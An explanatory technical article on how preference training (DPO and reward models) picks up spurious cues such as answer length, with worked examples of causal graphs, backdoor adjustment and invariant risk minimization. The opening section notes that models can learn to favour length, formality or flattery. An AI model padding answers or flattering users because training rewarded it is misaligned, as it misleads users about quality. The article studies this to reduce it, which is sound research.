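# Causal invariance and backdoor adjustment against spurious features in preference models

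## Preference models, environments and causal graphs

A preference model is a statistical model fitted to pairwise comparisons. People read two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and the model learns either to predict those choices or to write answers that people prefer. Developers use this step to turn a language model that continues text into a usable assistant. But the model learns whatever predicts the winner, whether or not developers intended it. If the winning answers in the training data tend to be longer, more formal or more agreeable, the model can come to favour length, formality or flattery, and it will continue to do so with users for whom those things have nothing to do with a good answer.

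Causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of interventions, offers some defences against spurious features. A developer can require the preference model to behave similarly across several data sources, or use the backdoor formula to adjust for outside influences that affect both the answers and the judgments of them. If nobody recorded the data sources, clustering the data may recover them. The main alternative is to construct pairs of answers that differ only in the unwanted cue and train the model on those.

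### From comparisons to a loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual way to collect preference data. A language model produces two responses to a prompt $x$, and a human labeller picks one. The dataset stores the prompt, the preferred response $y_w$ (w for winner) and the rejected response $y_l$ (l for loser).

Learning from such triples takes an assumption about how people choose, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which also serves to rank chess players. It gives every response a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and sets the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

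$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Rewards of 3 and 2 give the first response a 73% chance of winning. So do rewards of 103 and 102. Only the difference counts, and no quantity of comparisons can pin down the absolute level.

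A separate reward model learns $r$ from the data. Its margin on a pair is its reward for the preferred response minus its reward for the rejected one, and its loss on that pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.31 for a margin of 1, 0.69 for a margin of 0, and 1.31 for a margin of −1, where the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss.

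In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model then trains the policy. "Policy" here just means the language model, seen as a rule that gives each response a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. The policy earns reward and pays a penalty for drifting away from a fixed starting model, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the separate reward model. The policy that strikes the best balance between reward and drift has a known form,

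$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\beta > 0$ sets the strength of the penalty and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To solve for the reward, divide the policy's probability for the response by the reference policy's, take the logarithm, multiply it by $\beta$, and add $\beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward last term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization, or DPO:

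$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The ratio $\rho(y)$ is the policy's probability for a response divided by the reference policy's, and $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters.

For example, let $\beta = 0.5$, and suppose training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one, relative to the reference policy. The ratios are 2 and ½, with logarithms 0.69 and −0.69. The margin is therefore 0.5 × 1.39 = 0.69, the modelled probability of the recorded choice is 2/3, and the loss is 0.41. Before training, both ratios were 1, the margin was 0 and the loss was 0.69. The size of the next update is proportional to the probability that the model still gives to the wrong choice, here 1/3, so pairs that it already orders correctly with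 high confidence change the model little.

Neither loss contains any term for why a response won.

### Two cues and two groups of annotators

A simple preference model scores an answer by a weighted sum of its quality $q$ and length $\ell$, $r = a\,q + b\,\ell$. Its margin on a pair of answers is $a\,\Delta q + b\,\Delta \ell$, where $\Delta$ is the preferred answer's value minus the rejected answer's. Much of the theory uses this setting, although it looks too simple to represent a language model. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) show in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* that DPO reduces to logistic regression on such feature differences when the policy is log-linear, i.e. when the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of its features plus a constant for the prompt.

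Quality is the core feature, the property that the preference is meant to depend on. Some papers call it the "causal feature". Length is the spurious feature. It predicts the preferred answer in training but should not determine what the model does.

Now suppose the comparisons come in equal numbers from two groups of annotators, A and B. In this invented example, the better answer wins 80% of the time in both groups, while the longer answer wins 90% of the time in group A and 70% in group B. Within each group, whether the winner is the better answer is independent of whether it is the longer one. The model is later used on comparisons from a third group, C, whose members prefer shorter answers.

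| Rule | Group A | Group B | Held-out pairs, A and B mixed | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the better answer | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Pick the longer answer | 90% | 70% | 80% | 30% |

Each group is an environment, meaning a source or condition of data collection under which the link between spurious features and labels may differ. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses the term this way, drawing on earlier work on causal prediction. In its example, a classifier learns to tell cows from camels by the colour of the ground, because most of the cows stood in pasture and most of the camels in desert. It then fails on a cow at the beach. The move from groups A and B to group C is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

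The fourth column of the table shows a problem with the usual way of testing a model. Developers normally test on held-out data, a random slice of the comparisons kept back from training. This slice has the same correlations as the training set, including the accidental ones. The two rules therefore score the same on it, and more pairs from the same mixture would not separate them. Training on the mixture puts positive weight on both cues, so a fitted model doesn't have to choose between the rules. Labels showing which group each pair came from would separate the rules, but Arjovsky and colleagues observe that standard practice discards this information by shuffling all sources together before splitting off the test set.

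Real models show much the same pattern as the table. Moya and colleagues trained a language model with DPO to choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while building age, renovation year, chain tier, lobby size and number of employees were only correlated with the better choice in training. Accuracy on held-out pairs was 92%, but it fell to 74% when they suppressed this correlation and to 64% when they reversed it.

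Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, ran a more graded test using responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with scores for truthfulness and instruction-following. They generated labels from a formula that gave truthfulness a weight of ¼ and instruction-following a weight of ¾, then built training sets with different levels of correlation between the two scores. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs from the same distribution fell only slightly, from 69.3% to 67.6%. On pairs where the two scores ranked the responses in opposite orders, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. Both features are core here, so this kind of failure can occur without a spurious feature if two core features seldom vary separately in the training data.

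Deploying a reward model only on familiar prompts does not prevent distribution shift, because a policy trained against it starts to write responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Bias Substitution* that when someone edits a reward model to remove one bias, no score on a fixed audit set can show whether the edit removed the bias, pushed it onto some other feature, or overcorrected and made the resulting policy worse. This holds even if the auditor knows the true reward of every response in the set.

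### Seeing and setting

Splitting accuracy by group shows that length is an unstable cue, but not why length correlates with preference. The choice of remedy depends on the reason. Causal graphs can represent the possible explanations. In a causal graph, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second, and the arrows never lead from a variable back to itself.

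The do-operator distinguishes setting a variable's value from observing it. $P(Y \mid X = x)$ is the probability of $Y$ among the cases where $X$ equals $x$. $P(Y \mid do(X = x))$ is the probability of $Y$ if we intervene to set $X$ to $x$, regardless of what would normally determine it. On the graph, the intervention removes every arrow pointing into $X$ and leaves the others unchanged.

A worked example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) shows how much the two can differ. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9. On other days each probability is 0.1. She gets a migraine on 65% of the days when she eats a banana and 12% of the days when she doesn't. But bananas have no effect on her migraines, so if somebody made her eat one every day, or banned them, she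 would get a migraine on 26% of days either way. The deficiency is a confounder, a variable that influences both of the things being compared. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, give another example: motivated people are more likely to enrol in a job-training programme, and more likely to find work whether they enrol or not.

### Three graphs for the same correlation

An annotator's background can be a confounder because it affects both the text and the preference label. In the causal graph, the prompt has an arrow to the response, both have arrows to the label, and the annotator's background has arrows to the prompt and the label. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that this graph fits any dataset in which users write their own prompts and then judge the replies. In their example, medical experts ask about niche topics, so they receive replies full of jargon, and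 they also like detailed, technical replies. Jargon is therefore preferred in the pooled data, but a model trained on that data can't distinguish whether people in general like jargon or whether jargon mostly reaches the people who like it.

Assigning prompts at random would remove the arrow from background to prompt. Experts and laypeople would still disagree about what makes a good reply, but their backgrounds would no longer determine which replies they see. When randomisation is impossible but background is recorded, the backdoor formula is meant to calculate the same result from the observed data.

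**The feature is part of the text.** In this graph, the prompt and response jointly determine features such as quality and length, and only quality has an arrow to the label. Length predicts the label because thorough answers take more words. Length is a property of the text, not a confounder, which would influence the text from outside. Changing the length requires rewriting the answer, which may also change its quality.

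*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) handles this entanglement by dividing a text, in theory, into three parts according to their causes and effects. The first part is unaffected by the unwanted attribute. The second is affected by the attribute but has no effect on the label. The third, which causes the difficulty, is affected by the attribute and also affects the label. In the paper's example of product reviews, the label is the number of "helpful" votes and the unwanted attribute is the reviewer's sentiment. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which really is more helpful. A model that ignored everything affected by enthusiasm would also ignore the useful detail.

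**Length itself sways the annotators.** This case adds an arrow from length to the label in the previous graph. The invented figures for groups A and B can't be explained without something like this arrow. In group A, the winner is both better and longer in 72% of pairs (0.8 × 0.9) and neither in 2%, so the longer answer is also the better one in 74%. If only quality influenced these annotators, the longer answer would win about 64% of pairs (0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2), but it wins 90%. The same calculation for group B predicts 57%, against an actual 70%. If the excess comes from length itself, both groups reward length beyond its association with quality, and group A does so more than group B.

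### "Spurious" is partly a decision

The arrow from length to label makes it hard to call length spurious, because statisticians normally call a correlation spurious when it is not causal. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024), hereafter *Pragmatic Frames*, illustrates this usage with tides and the brightness of the night, which are correlated because both follow the phase of the moon. By that standard, length is not spurious for group A, since lengthening an answer without changing anything else makes these annotators more likely to choose it. The standard also fails in the other direction, because a non-causal correlation can still be useful to someone who only wants to predict, as the brightness of the night predicts the tide reasonably well.

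Arjovsky and colleagues instead call a correlation spurious if one does not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. Length is spurious by this test because its link to preference weakens from group A to group B. If every annotator shared group A's taste for long answers, the correlation would be causal and stable, but a developer could still reasonably not want an assistant that pads its answers.

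The remaining basis for calling a feature spurious is the developer's intention. Veitch and colleagues informally define a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something that "an analyst thinks shouldn't matter", so what counts as spurious depends on the analyst and the application. Moya and colleagues likewise call a feature spurious because it should not determine the policy's behaviour, and they grant that it may influence annotators. That influence is hard to reconcile with their formal assumption that human preferences stay the same when the spurious features change and the core features are held fixed. The assumption matches the second graph and excludes the third. It could still hold if "human preferences" means what people would want on reflection, but the labels in a dataset record what people clicked.

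The decision often needs to be more specific than "ignore length". In the sample in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen responses are only slightly longer on average than rejected ones, and some of that difference may be deserved. *One Bias After Another* (2026) sets a narrower target for reward models that score school mathematics answers: length should not affect the reward only when correctness is the same. In its tests, an older model rewarded verbosity, while some state-of-the-art models overcorrected and penalised it.

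Collecting more comparisons would not let the developer determine whether length is a bias or part of what people value. Lamparth and colleagues stress that many different reward functions explain the same preference data equally well, and each answer is true under some of them.

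## How preference training comes to rely on spurious features

For log-linear policies, Moya and colleagues calculated how much weight DPO gives to a spurious feature, given unlimited comparisons. The weight depends only on a few averages over the training pairs, so it can be checked by hand. They conclude that some reliance on spurious features is almost unavoidable. However, the reliance disappears if annotators judge by the core features alone and the model has access to those features.

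### The weights at the optimum

Put the features of a response into a vector $\phi$, with $\Delta$ again meaning preferred minus rejected. Let $\theta$ be the change in the policy's feature weights since the reference policy. The margin on a pair is then $\beta\theta^\top\Delta\phi$, and the slope of the average DPO loss is

$$\nabla L(\theta) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\big(1-\sigma(\beta\theta^\top\Delta\phi)\big)\,\Delta\phi\big].$$

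Each pair pulls the weights in the direction of its own feature difference, with strength $1-\sigma$, the probability still given to the wrong choice. At the optimum the pulls balance. The logistic function usually rules out solving for that point directly, so Moya and colleagues replace it with a straight line, $\sigma(z) \approx \tfrac12 + \tfrac z4$. The error is below 0.02 for margins up to 1 in size and below 0.12 for margins up to 2. With this replacement, the balance condition becomes

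$$\Sigma\,\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu, \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi], \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top].$$

The vector $\mu$ holds the average differences, such as how much longer the preferred answer is. The matrix $\Sigma$ holds the average squares and products of differences. Its entries are raw second moments, computed without subtracting the means, although the paper often calls them correlations.

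Take two features, quality and length, scaled so that each difference has a mean square of 1, and let $c$ be the mean of their product. The solution is

$$\theta_q = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu_q - c\,\mu_\ell}{1-c^2}, \qquad \theta_\ell = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu_\ell - c\,\mu_q}{1-c^2}.$$

The weight on length has two parts. Moya and colleagues call the part from $\mu_\ell$ "mean bias" and the part from $c\,\mu_q$ "correlation leakage", which they describe as weight meant for core features that leaks into spurious ones. The second name is a little misleading because the term has a minus sign, so leakage lowers the weight on length if better answers tend to be longer. In that case, $c\,\mu_q$ is the length difference to expect simply because winners are better, and length gets a positive weight only if the actual difference exceeds that amount.

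Here are three cases with $\beta = 1$, $c = 0.5$ and a mean quality difference of 0.3.

| Mean length difference | Mean bias | Leakage | Weight on length | Weight on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.72 | −0.40 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 0.15 | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.40 | −0.40 | 0.80 |

In the last row, the model learns to penalise length even though winners are, on average, no longer than losers. This is reasonable because better answers tend to be longer and tend to win, so winners would be longer on average unless something in the labels counted against length.

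By the theorem, the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero if $\Sigma$ is invertible and either the mean spurious difference or the core-spurious product is nonzero. "Generically" means that exceptions can exist but have measure zero, so drawing $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ at random from a continuous distribution would produce one with probability zero. The middle row is an exception because both quantities are nonzero but the weight on length is zero.

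### What more data does not fix

Suppose a developer trains on the first row's data and deploys the model where every length difference has the opposite sign but quality differences and labels stay the same. The expected margin, $\beta\theta^\top\mu$, is 0.44 × 0.3 + 0.32 × 0.27, or about 0.22, in training. In deployment the length term becomes negative, and the margin falls to about 0.05. A model fitted to quality alone would have a weight of 0.60 and an expected margin of 0.18 in both training and deployment.

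The losses below come from expanding the DPO loss to second order, $-\log\sigma(z) \approx 0.693 - z/2 + z^2/8$.

| Model | Margin in training | Margin after reversal | Loss in training | Loss after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality 0.44, length 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.639 | 0.690 |
| Quality 0.60 only | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.648 | 0.648 |

Using length lowers the loss by about 0.01 in training but raises it by about 0.04 after the reversal, when the model does barely better than random guessing, which has a loss of 0.693.

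Moya and colleagues split the deployment error into two parts. Let $J_Q(\theta)$ be the average log-likelihood on deployment data, i.e. minus the loss. Let $\theta_Q$ be the best weights for that data, $\theta_{\text{train}}$ the weights that unlimited training data would give, and $\hat\theta$ the weights from the $n$ pairs actually collected. Then

$$J_Q(\theta_Q) - J_Q(\hat\theta) = \underbrace{J_Q(\theta_Q) - J_Q(\theta_{\text{train}})}_{\text{shift term}} + \underbrace{J_Q(\theta_{\text{train}}) - J_Q(\hat\theta)}_{\text{estimation term}}.$$

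Collecting more pairs from the same source brings $\hat\theta$ closer to $\theta_{\text{train}}$, which shrinks the estimation term but not the shift term, because the shift term doesn't contain $n$.

The bound on the estimation term depends on a radius around $\theta_{\text{train}}$. Apart from a small constant due to regularisation, this radius shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. With the settings of the deployment experiment (ten features, 95% confidence), it falls from 0.73 at 200 pairs to 0.06 at 50,000. The bound also assumes that margins stay small at deployment and that the loss is not much more sharply curved there than in training.

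In the example, the best weights for the reversed data are 0.44 on quality and −0.32 on length, with a loss of 0.639. The shift term is therefore 0.690 − 0.639 = 0.051. But the model that ignores length also has a shift term of about 0.01, because the best predictor of the reversed labels penalises length. A developer who wants an assistant to ignore length should not want that predictor either. The shift term measures how far a model is from predicting deployment labels as well as possible, so it is only a rough measure of reliance on spurious features.

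Moya and colleagues also give a shortcut for estimating the damage. If the core averages don't change, the objective changes by roughly half the change in the expected margin. Here that gives a drop of 0.086, while the second-order calculation gives 0.051. The shortcut is useful for finding the direction of the effect and for seeing that it is driven by the product of the spurious weight and the shift in the average spurious difference.

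### Annotators who judge by quality alone

The case in the middle row of the first table occurs whenever annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and respond only to core features, even though it requires a length difference of exactly 0.15.

To see this, put the two responses to each prompt in an arbitrary order, ignoring for now which one won, and let $d$ be the first response's features minus the second's. Let $p(d)$ be the probability that the annotator prefers the first. Averaging the slope of the loss over the two possible labels gives

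$$\nabla L(\theta) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\big(p(d) - \sigma(\beta\theta^\top d)\big)\,d\big].$$

If annotators respond only to core features, then $p(d) = \sigma(w^\top d_{\text{core}})$ for some weights $w$. Setting the model's core weights to $w/\beta$ and its spurious weights to zero makes its probability equal the annotators' on every pair, so the bracket vanishes everywhere and the slope is zero. The loss is strictly convex when $\Sigma$ is invertible, so this is the only optimum. The spurious weight is therefore exactly zero however strongly length and quality are correlated, and this result does not depend on the straight-line approximation.

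The approximate formula gives the same result. For small margins, annotators with weight $w$ on quality produce $\mu_q = w/2$ and $\mu_\ell = c\,w/2$, so $\mu_\ell = c\,\mu_q$ and the two channels cancel. With $w = 0.6$ and $c = 0.5$, $\mu_q$ is 0.3 and $\mu_\ell$ is 0.15, as in the middle row. If the feature differences are Gaussian before labelling, $\mu_\ell = c\,\mu_q$ holds exactly, even for strong preferences.

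*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites a large body of work showing that maximum likelihood estimation recovers the true parameters when the data follow the Bradley-Terry model. Minimising the DPO loss for a log-linear policy is maximum likelihood estimation, and the true parameter for length is zero.

Moya and colleagues acknowledge in their proof that the two channels can cancel, and they set this case aside because it has measure zero. The theorem is correct as stated, but the measure-zero argument relies on $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ varying independently. In a real dataset they can't, because the way annotators choose links the two. In the paper's set-up, spurious features have a true weight of zero, so if annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, the two channels cancel in every dataset.

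The paper says that its theory does not require Bradley-Terry annotators, but the theorem describes a real problem only if something departs from the Bradley-Terry model. *Selective Tie Learning*, the follow-up by Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), again assumes that preferences depend only on core features and again says that DPO relies on spurious correlations however much data it has. That conclusion doesn't follow from the assumption without a further condition.

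### Growth early in training

A model can rely on length temporarily during training even when the optimal weight on length is zero. All weights start at zero, so every preference pair's gradient is initially scaled by ½, and gradient descent moves the length weight in the direction of $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\mu_\ell$, where $\mu_\ell$ is the mean length difference between the preferred and rejected responses. If preferred responses are longer on average, the length weight rises from the first step.

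Take the middle row again and measure training time $t$ as the learning rate times the number of steps. For small steps, the straight-line approximation gives

$$\theta_\ell(t) = 0.3\,\big(e^{-t/8} - e^{-3t/8}\big).$$

The weight on length rises to about 0.12 at $t \approx 4.4$, when the weight on quality is 0.37, and then falls back towards zero. Early on, wins that quality explains also raise the weight on length. As the weight on quality grows, it accounts for more of those wins, and the pairs in which the longer answer lost bring the weight on length back down. A developer who stopped training at the peak would have a model that gives length nearly a third as much weight as quality, although the annotators gave it none.

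Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) give a more pessimistic account in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation*. They study language models that recommend items such as products and films, where popularity or the season may influence both what users see and what they choose. They found that after DPO training, a model recommended items from the most popular groups more often and items from the least popular groups less often. According to Proposition 3.1, which they offer as an explanation, if an environmental feature is more common among preferred responses, DPO keeps increasing its weight $w_E$ as training proceeds. This proposition motivates their method, CausalDPO.

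The proof writes the log-probability of a response as $w_E f_E$ plus a term for everything else, where $f_E$ measures how well the response fits the environment. The slope of the loss with respect to $w_E$ is then

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\big(1-\sigma(\text{margin})\big)\,\big(f_E(y_w) - f_E(y_l)\big)\big].$$

The slope need not be negative, so $w_E$ need not rise. Zhao and colleagues reason that both must happen because the first factor is always positive and the second is positive on average, but the first factor varies from pair to pair. It is largest on the pairs the model gets wrong, which may be just those where $f_E$ favours the rejected response.

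A small example shows how the argument fails. Suppose popularity is the only feature, with a difference of +1 in 60% of pairs and −1 in the other 40%, and $\beta = 1$. At $w_E = 0$ the net pull is ½ × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.1, so the weight rises. At $w_E = 0.405$ the model gives the more popular item a 60% chance of winning. The 60% of pairs it orders correctly now pull the weight up with strength 0.4, and the other 40% pull it down with strength 0.6, so the net pull is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. The weight stops growing even though the average difference in popularity is still +0.2.

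The proof's next step assumes a constant expected gradient "for simplicity" and concludes that $w_E$ grows without limit, in proportion to the number of steps. In the example, the weight would reach 20 after 100 units of training time, and the predicted probability that the popular item wins would be close to 1, although it wins 60% of the time in the data. The proof also drops the other features from the margin, and in the quality-and-length case those features reverse the growth. So the proposition describes only the first steps away from the reference policy and can't be used to predict where training ends up.

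The weights keep growing when the model can order every training pair correctly, because no finite set of weights then minimises the loss. A large model trained on few pairs may be in that position. Even then, the growth slows because the gradient shrinks as the margins grow.

Zhao and colleagues also bound the error under distribution shift by $2C|w_E|$ times the average distance between the training and test distributions of the environment, where $C$ limits the size of $f_E$. Like the shortcut of Moya and colleagues, this bound multiplies reliance by shift. But it is only an upper limit, so it can increase even when the error does not.

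### The log-linear experiments

Moya and colleagues tested their formula on simulated data with five core and five spurious features. The formula matched the learned spurious weights when margins were small but underestimated them at larger margins, because the logistic curve flattens out and a given average difference then moves the weights further. Multiplying the formula's values by ¼ and dividing by the curve's average slope restored the match. But that slope comes from the fitted model, so the corrected formula explains the result more than it predicts it.

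For the main test, the paper describes annotators who respond to the full feature difference, spurious part included. This departs from its own assumption that spurious features leave preferences unchanged. A further experiment is more informative because it compares three ways of generating data, each with 10,000 pairs, 15,000 training steps and 30 repetitions:

- With feature differences drawn directly from a Gaussian distribution with an arbitrary mean, and no annotator model behind them, the spurious weights rose towards the value in the formula. Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ really are free to vary independently.
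- With Bradley-Terry annotators who also rewarded spurious features, the spurious weights ended up well away from zero and the corrected formula matched them.
- With Bradley-Terry annotators who used only core features, the spurious weights overshot, drifted back down, and were still above the formula's value when training stopped.

The paper attributes the third result to margins that had grown too large for the linear approximation, but this can't fully explain it, because the exact optimum in this case has no spurious weight at any margin. In the worked example, the spurious weight also rises before falling to zero, so the run may have been too short. With this experiment's learning rate, number of steps and $\beta$ of 0.5, the worked example's weight on length would still be about a quarter of its peak. Sampling noise adds a little more, because the norm of an estimated weight vector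 is almost never exactly zero.

The deployment experiment is harder to explain. Training sets ranged from 200 to 50,000 pairs, and the test data reversed the sign of the spurious features. With more training data, accuracy on the training distribution rose slightly, while accuracy on the reversed data levelled off just below chance. Yet the paper lists a labelling rule that uses only core features, and describes the spurious features as correlated with them. If that correlation were the spurious features' only link to the labels, a model trained on 50,000 pairs should do about equally well on both test sets.

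The experiment capped the size of the weights, which can force a model to spread weight onto correlated features. But in the simple case where each spurious feature is Gaussian and tracks one core feature, accuracy stays above chance even with a cap. For accuracy to fall below chance, the spurious features must be more closely connected to the labels, for instance if the simulation generated those features from the labels. The plateau is good evidence that a shift term can persist, but it does not show that unbiased annotators would produce one.

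### Why reliance persists

A model trained to completion on unlimited data keeps a weight on a spurious feature only if that feature provides information about the label that the core features don't.

**The model measures quality imperfectly.** Even if annotators respond only to quality, the model has to infer it from the text. Suppose the model observes quality plus independent noise of equal variance, with the other figures as in the middle row. The optimal weight on measured quality drops from 0.60 to 0.26, and the weight on length rises from 0 to 0.17, because length now adds indirect information about quality. Similarly, in the neural-network experiments of Moya and colleagues, the core features measure a hidden quality with noise, while a separate shortcut tracks it almost perfectly. Imperfect measurement is probably the most common case in practice, because no language model observes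 quality directly.

**The model has the wrong form.** If each further improvement in quality matters less to annotators but the model is linear in quality, length can account for part of the resulting error. Some mismatches don't have this effect. For example, if annotators flip 10% of their labels at random, both averages in $\mu$ shrink by the same fraction, so the two channels in the middle row still cancel.

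Some developers build preference pairs from two models and always label one model's answers as preferred, without having annotators judge them. Any consistent feature of that model's answers then predicts the label, even if it is unrelated to quality. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compared data from a single pair of models with data from a pool of models and an external judge, holding the prompts and the quality gap fixed. Reward accuracy, the share of pairs that the trained model orders correctly, differed by about 27% between the two datasets, although it should have been similar if DPO had learned only the intended preference. The paper takes this as a sign that the single-pair data contain other systematic signals, but the difference alone doesn't show what they are.

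If a core and a spurious feature always change together, $\Sigma$ is not invertible and the theorem doesn't apply. In one of the reward-model examples in Moya and colleagues, the spurious feature changes only when one particular core feature does, and by the same amount. The true weights are 0.1 on the core feature and 0 on the spurious one, but any two weights that add up to 0.1 fit equally well. Gradient descent from zero would give each feature a weight of 0.05, and more comparisons of the same kind would not reveal the true weights. The hotel experiment comes close to this case, with a correlation strength of 0.99 and a single pass over 5,000 pairs.

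**Annotators reward the feature.** The first row of the table, with weights of 0.44 and 0.32, is what Bradley-Terry annotators with those weights would produce at small margins. If the annotators are like this, DPO has learned their taste correctly, and more comparisons from them would only make the estimate more precise. The problem is that the developer wanted something else, or that later users have different tastes.

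The invented annotator groups A and B show both problems. Their preferences are too strong for the straight-line approximation, but the exact DPO solution is easy to find. If we code each feature difference as +1 or −1 and set $\beta = 1$, each weight is the log-odds that the winner has the feature. The weight on length is 2.20 in group A, where the longer response wins 90% of the time, 0.85 in group B (70%) and 1.39 in the two groups combined (80%). The weight on quality is 1.39 in all three cases.

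## Invariance across known environments

The best weight on quality is the same in annotator groups A and B, but the best weight on length drops from 2.20 in A to 0.85 in B. If the developer recorded which pairs came from which group, training can use this difference to reject length. Several methods try to do this by requiring something about the model to be the same across environments. They differ in what must be the same, and some would keep length.

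### Same predictor, same outputs or lowest worst loss

Arjovsky and colleagues ask for the same optimal predictor. They split a model into a representation $\Phi$, which extracts features from the input, and a predictor $w$, which turns those features into a score. The representation "elicits an invariant predictor" if a single $w$ minimises the loss in every environment at once. For the logistic loss, this means that the label $Y$ depends on the extracted features in the same way everywhere:

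$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e)=h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'})=h]$$

for all environments $e$ and $e'$ and every value $h$ that occurs in both. Quality alone passes this test in groups A and B, because the better answer wins 80% of the time in each. Quality and length together fail it.

Other methods require the model's outputs to have the same distribution in every environment. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, separate the two ideas: one constrains the distribution of $\Phi(X)$, the other the distribution of the label given $\Phi(X)$. The difference matters when sources vary in difficulty. Suppose one source compares a strong language model with a weak one, and another compares two strong ones. Quality differences are larger in the first source, so a reward model that scored quality perfectly would give larger margins there,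 and a penalty on unequal distributions would punish it for being right. (Some reward models apply such a penalty across values of a named feature, such as length, instead of across sources.)

Group robustness requires no stability at all. It minimises the loss in the worst environment,

$$\min_f \max_e R^e(f),$$

where $R^e(f)$ is the average loss of model $f$ in environment $e$. In groups A and B this keeps length. Whenever length has a positive weight, group B has the higher loss, because longer answers win less often there. Training therefore minimises group B's loss and settles on group B's own length weight, 0.85. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a general version: under mild regularity conditions, the worst-case solution is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the environments' losses. If length helps in every training environment, it helps in every average of them.

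Their example for comparing the methods is a chain in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$. $X_1$ and the noise in $Y$ each have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. A regression of $Y$ on both variables gives $X_2$ a weight of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, although $X_2$ is only an effect of $Y$, and the prediction fails badly if someone sets $X_2$ directly. Pooling and worst-case training both keep a large weight on $X_2$. Matching distributions rejects $X_1$, the true cause, because its variance changes. An older method, invariant causal prediction, searches for a set of variables whose prediction errors have the same distribution in every environment, but it fails because the noise in $Y$ also changes. Only the regression of $Y$ on $X_1$ alone has the same weight, 1, in both environments.

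### Invariant risk minimization in numbers

In this example, two environments share the earlier settings of $\beta = 1$, a mean quality difference of 0.3, and a mean product of quality and length differences of 0.5. The mean length difference is 0.27 in environment 1 and 0.03 in environment 2. Environment 1 supplies 80% of the pairs.

| Model | Weight on quality | Weight on length | Loss in environment 1 | Loss in environment 2 |
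|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for environment 1 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.639 | 0.677 |
| Best for environment 2 | 0.76 | −0.32 | 0.677 | 0.639 |
| Pooled 80/20 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.640 | 0.663 |
| Quality only | 0.60 | 0 | 0.648 | 0.648 |

The best weight on length changes sign between the environments, while a model that sees only quality has the same best weight, 0.60, in both. Pooling leaves a length weight of 0.19. An equal mixture would leave none, but only because the two environments happen to err by the same amount in opposite directions, and a mixture with more pairs from environment 2 would penalise length. So the pooled model's attitude to length depends on how many pairs each source supplied. (Worst-case training also ends up at quality alone here, for the same reason of symmetry.)

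Invariant risk minimization, or IRM, turns the first demand into a training objective:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

Each constraint contains an optimisation problem of its own, which makes the objective very hard to solve. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the constraints with a penalty. The representation now produces the score directly, and $w$ shrinks to a single number, fixed at 1, that multiplies it:

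$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\, \big\|\nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi)\big\|^2 \Big].$$

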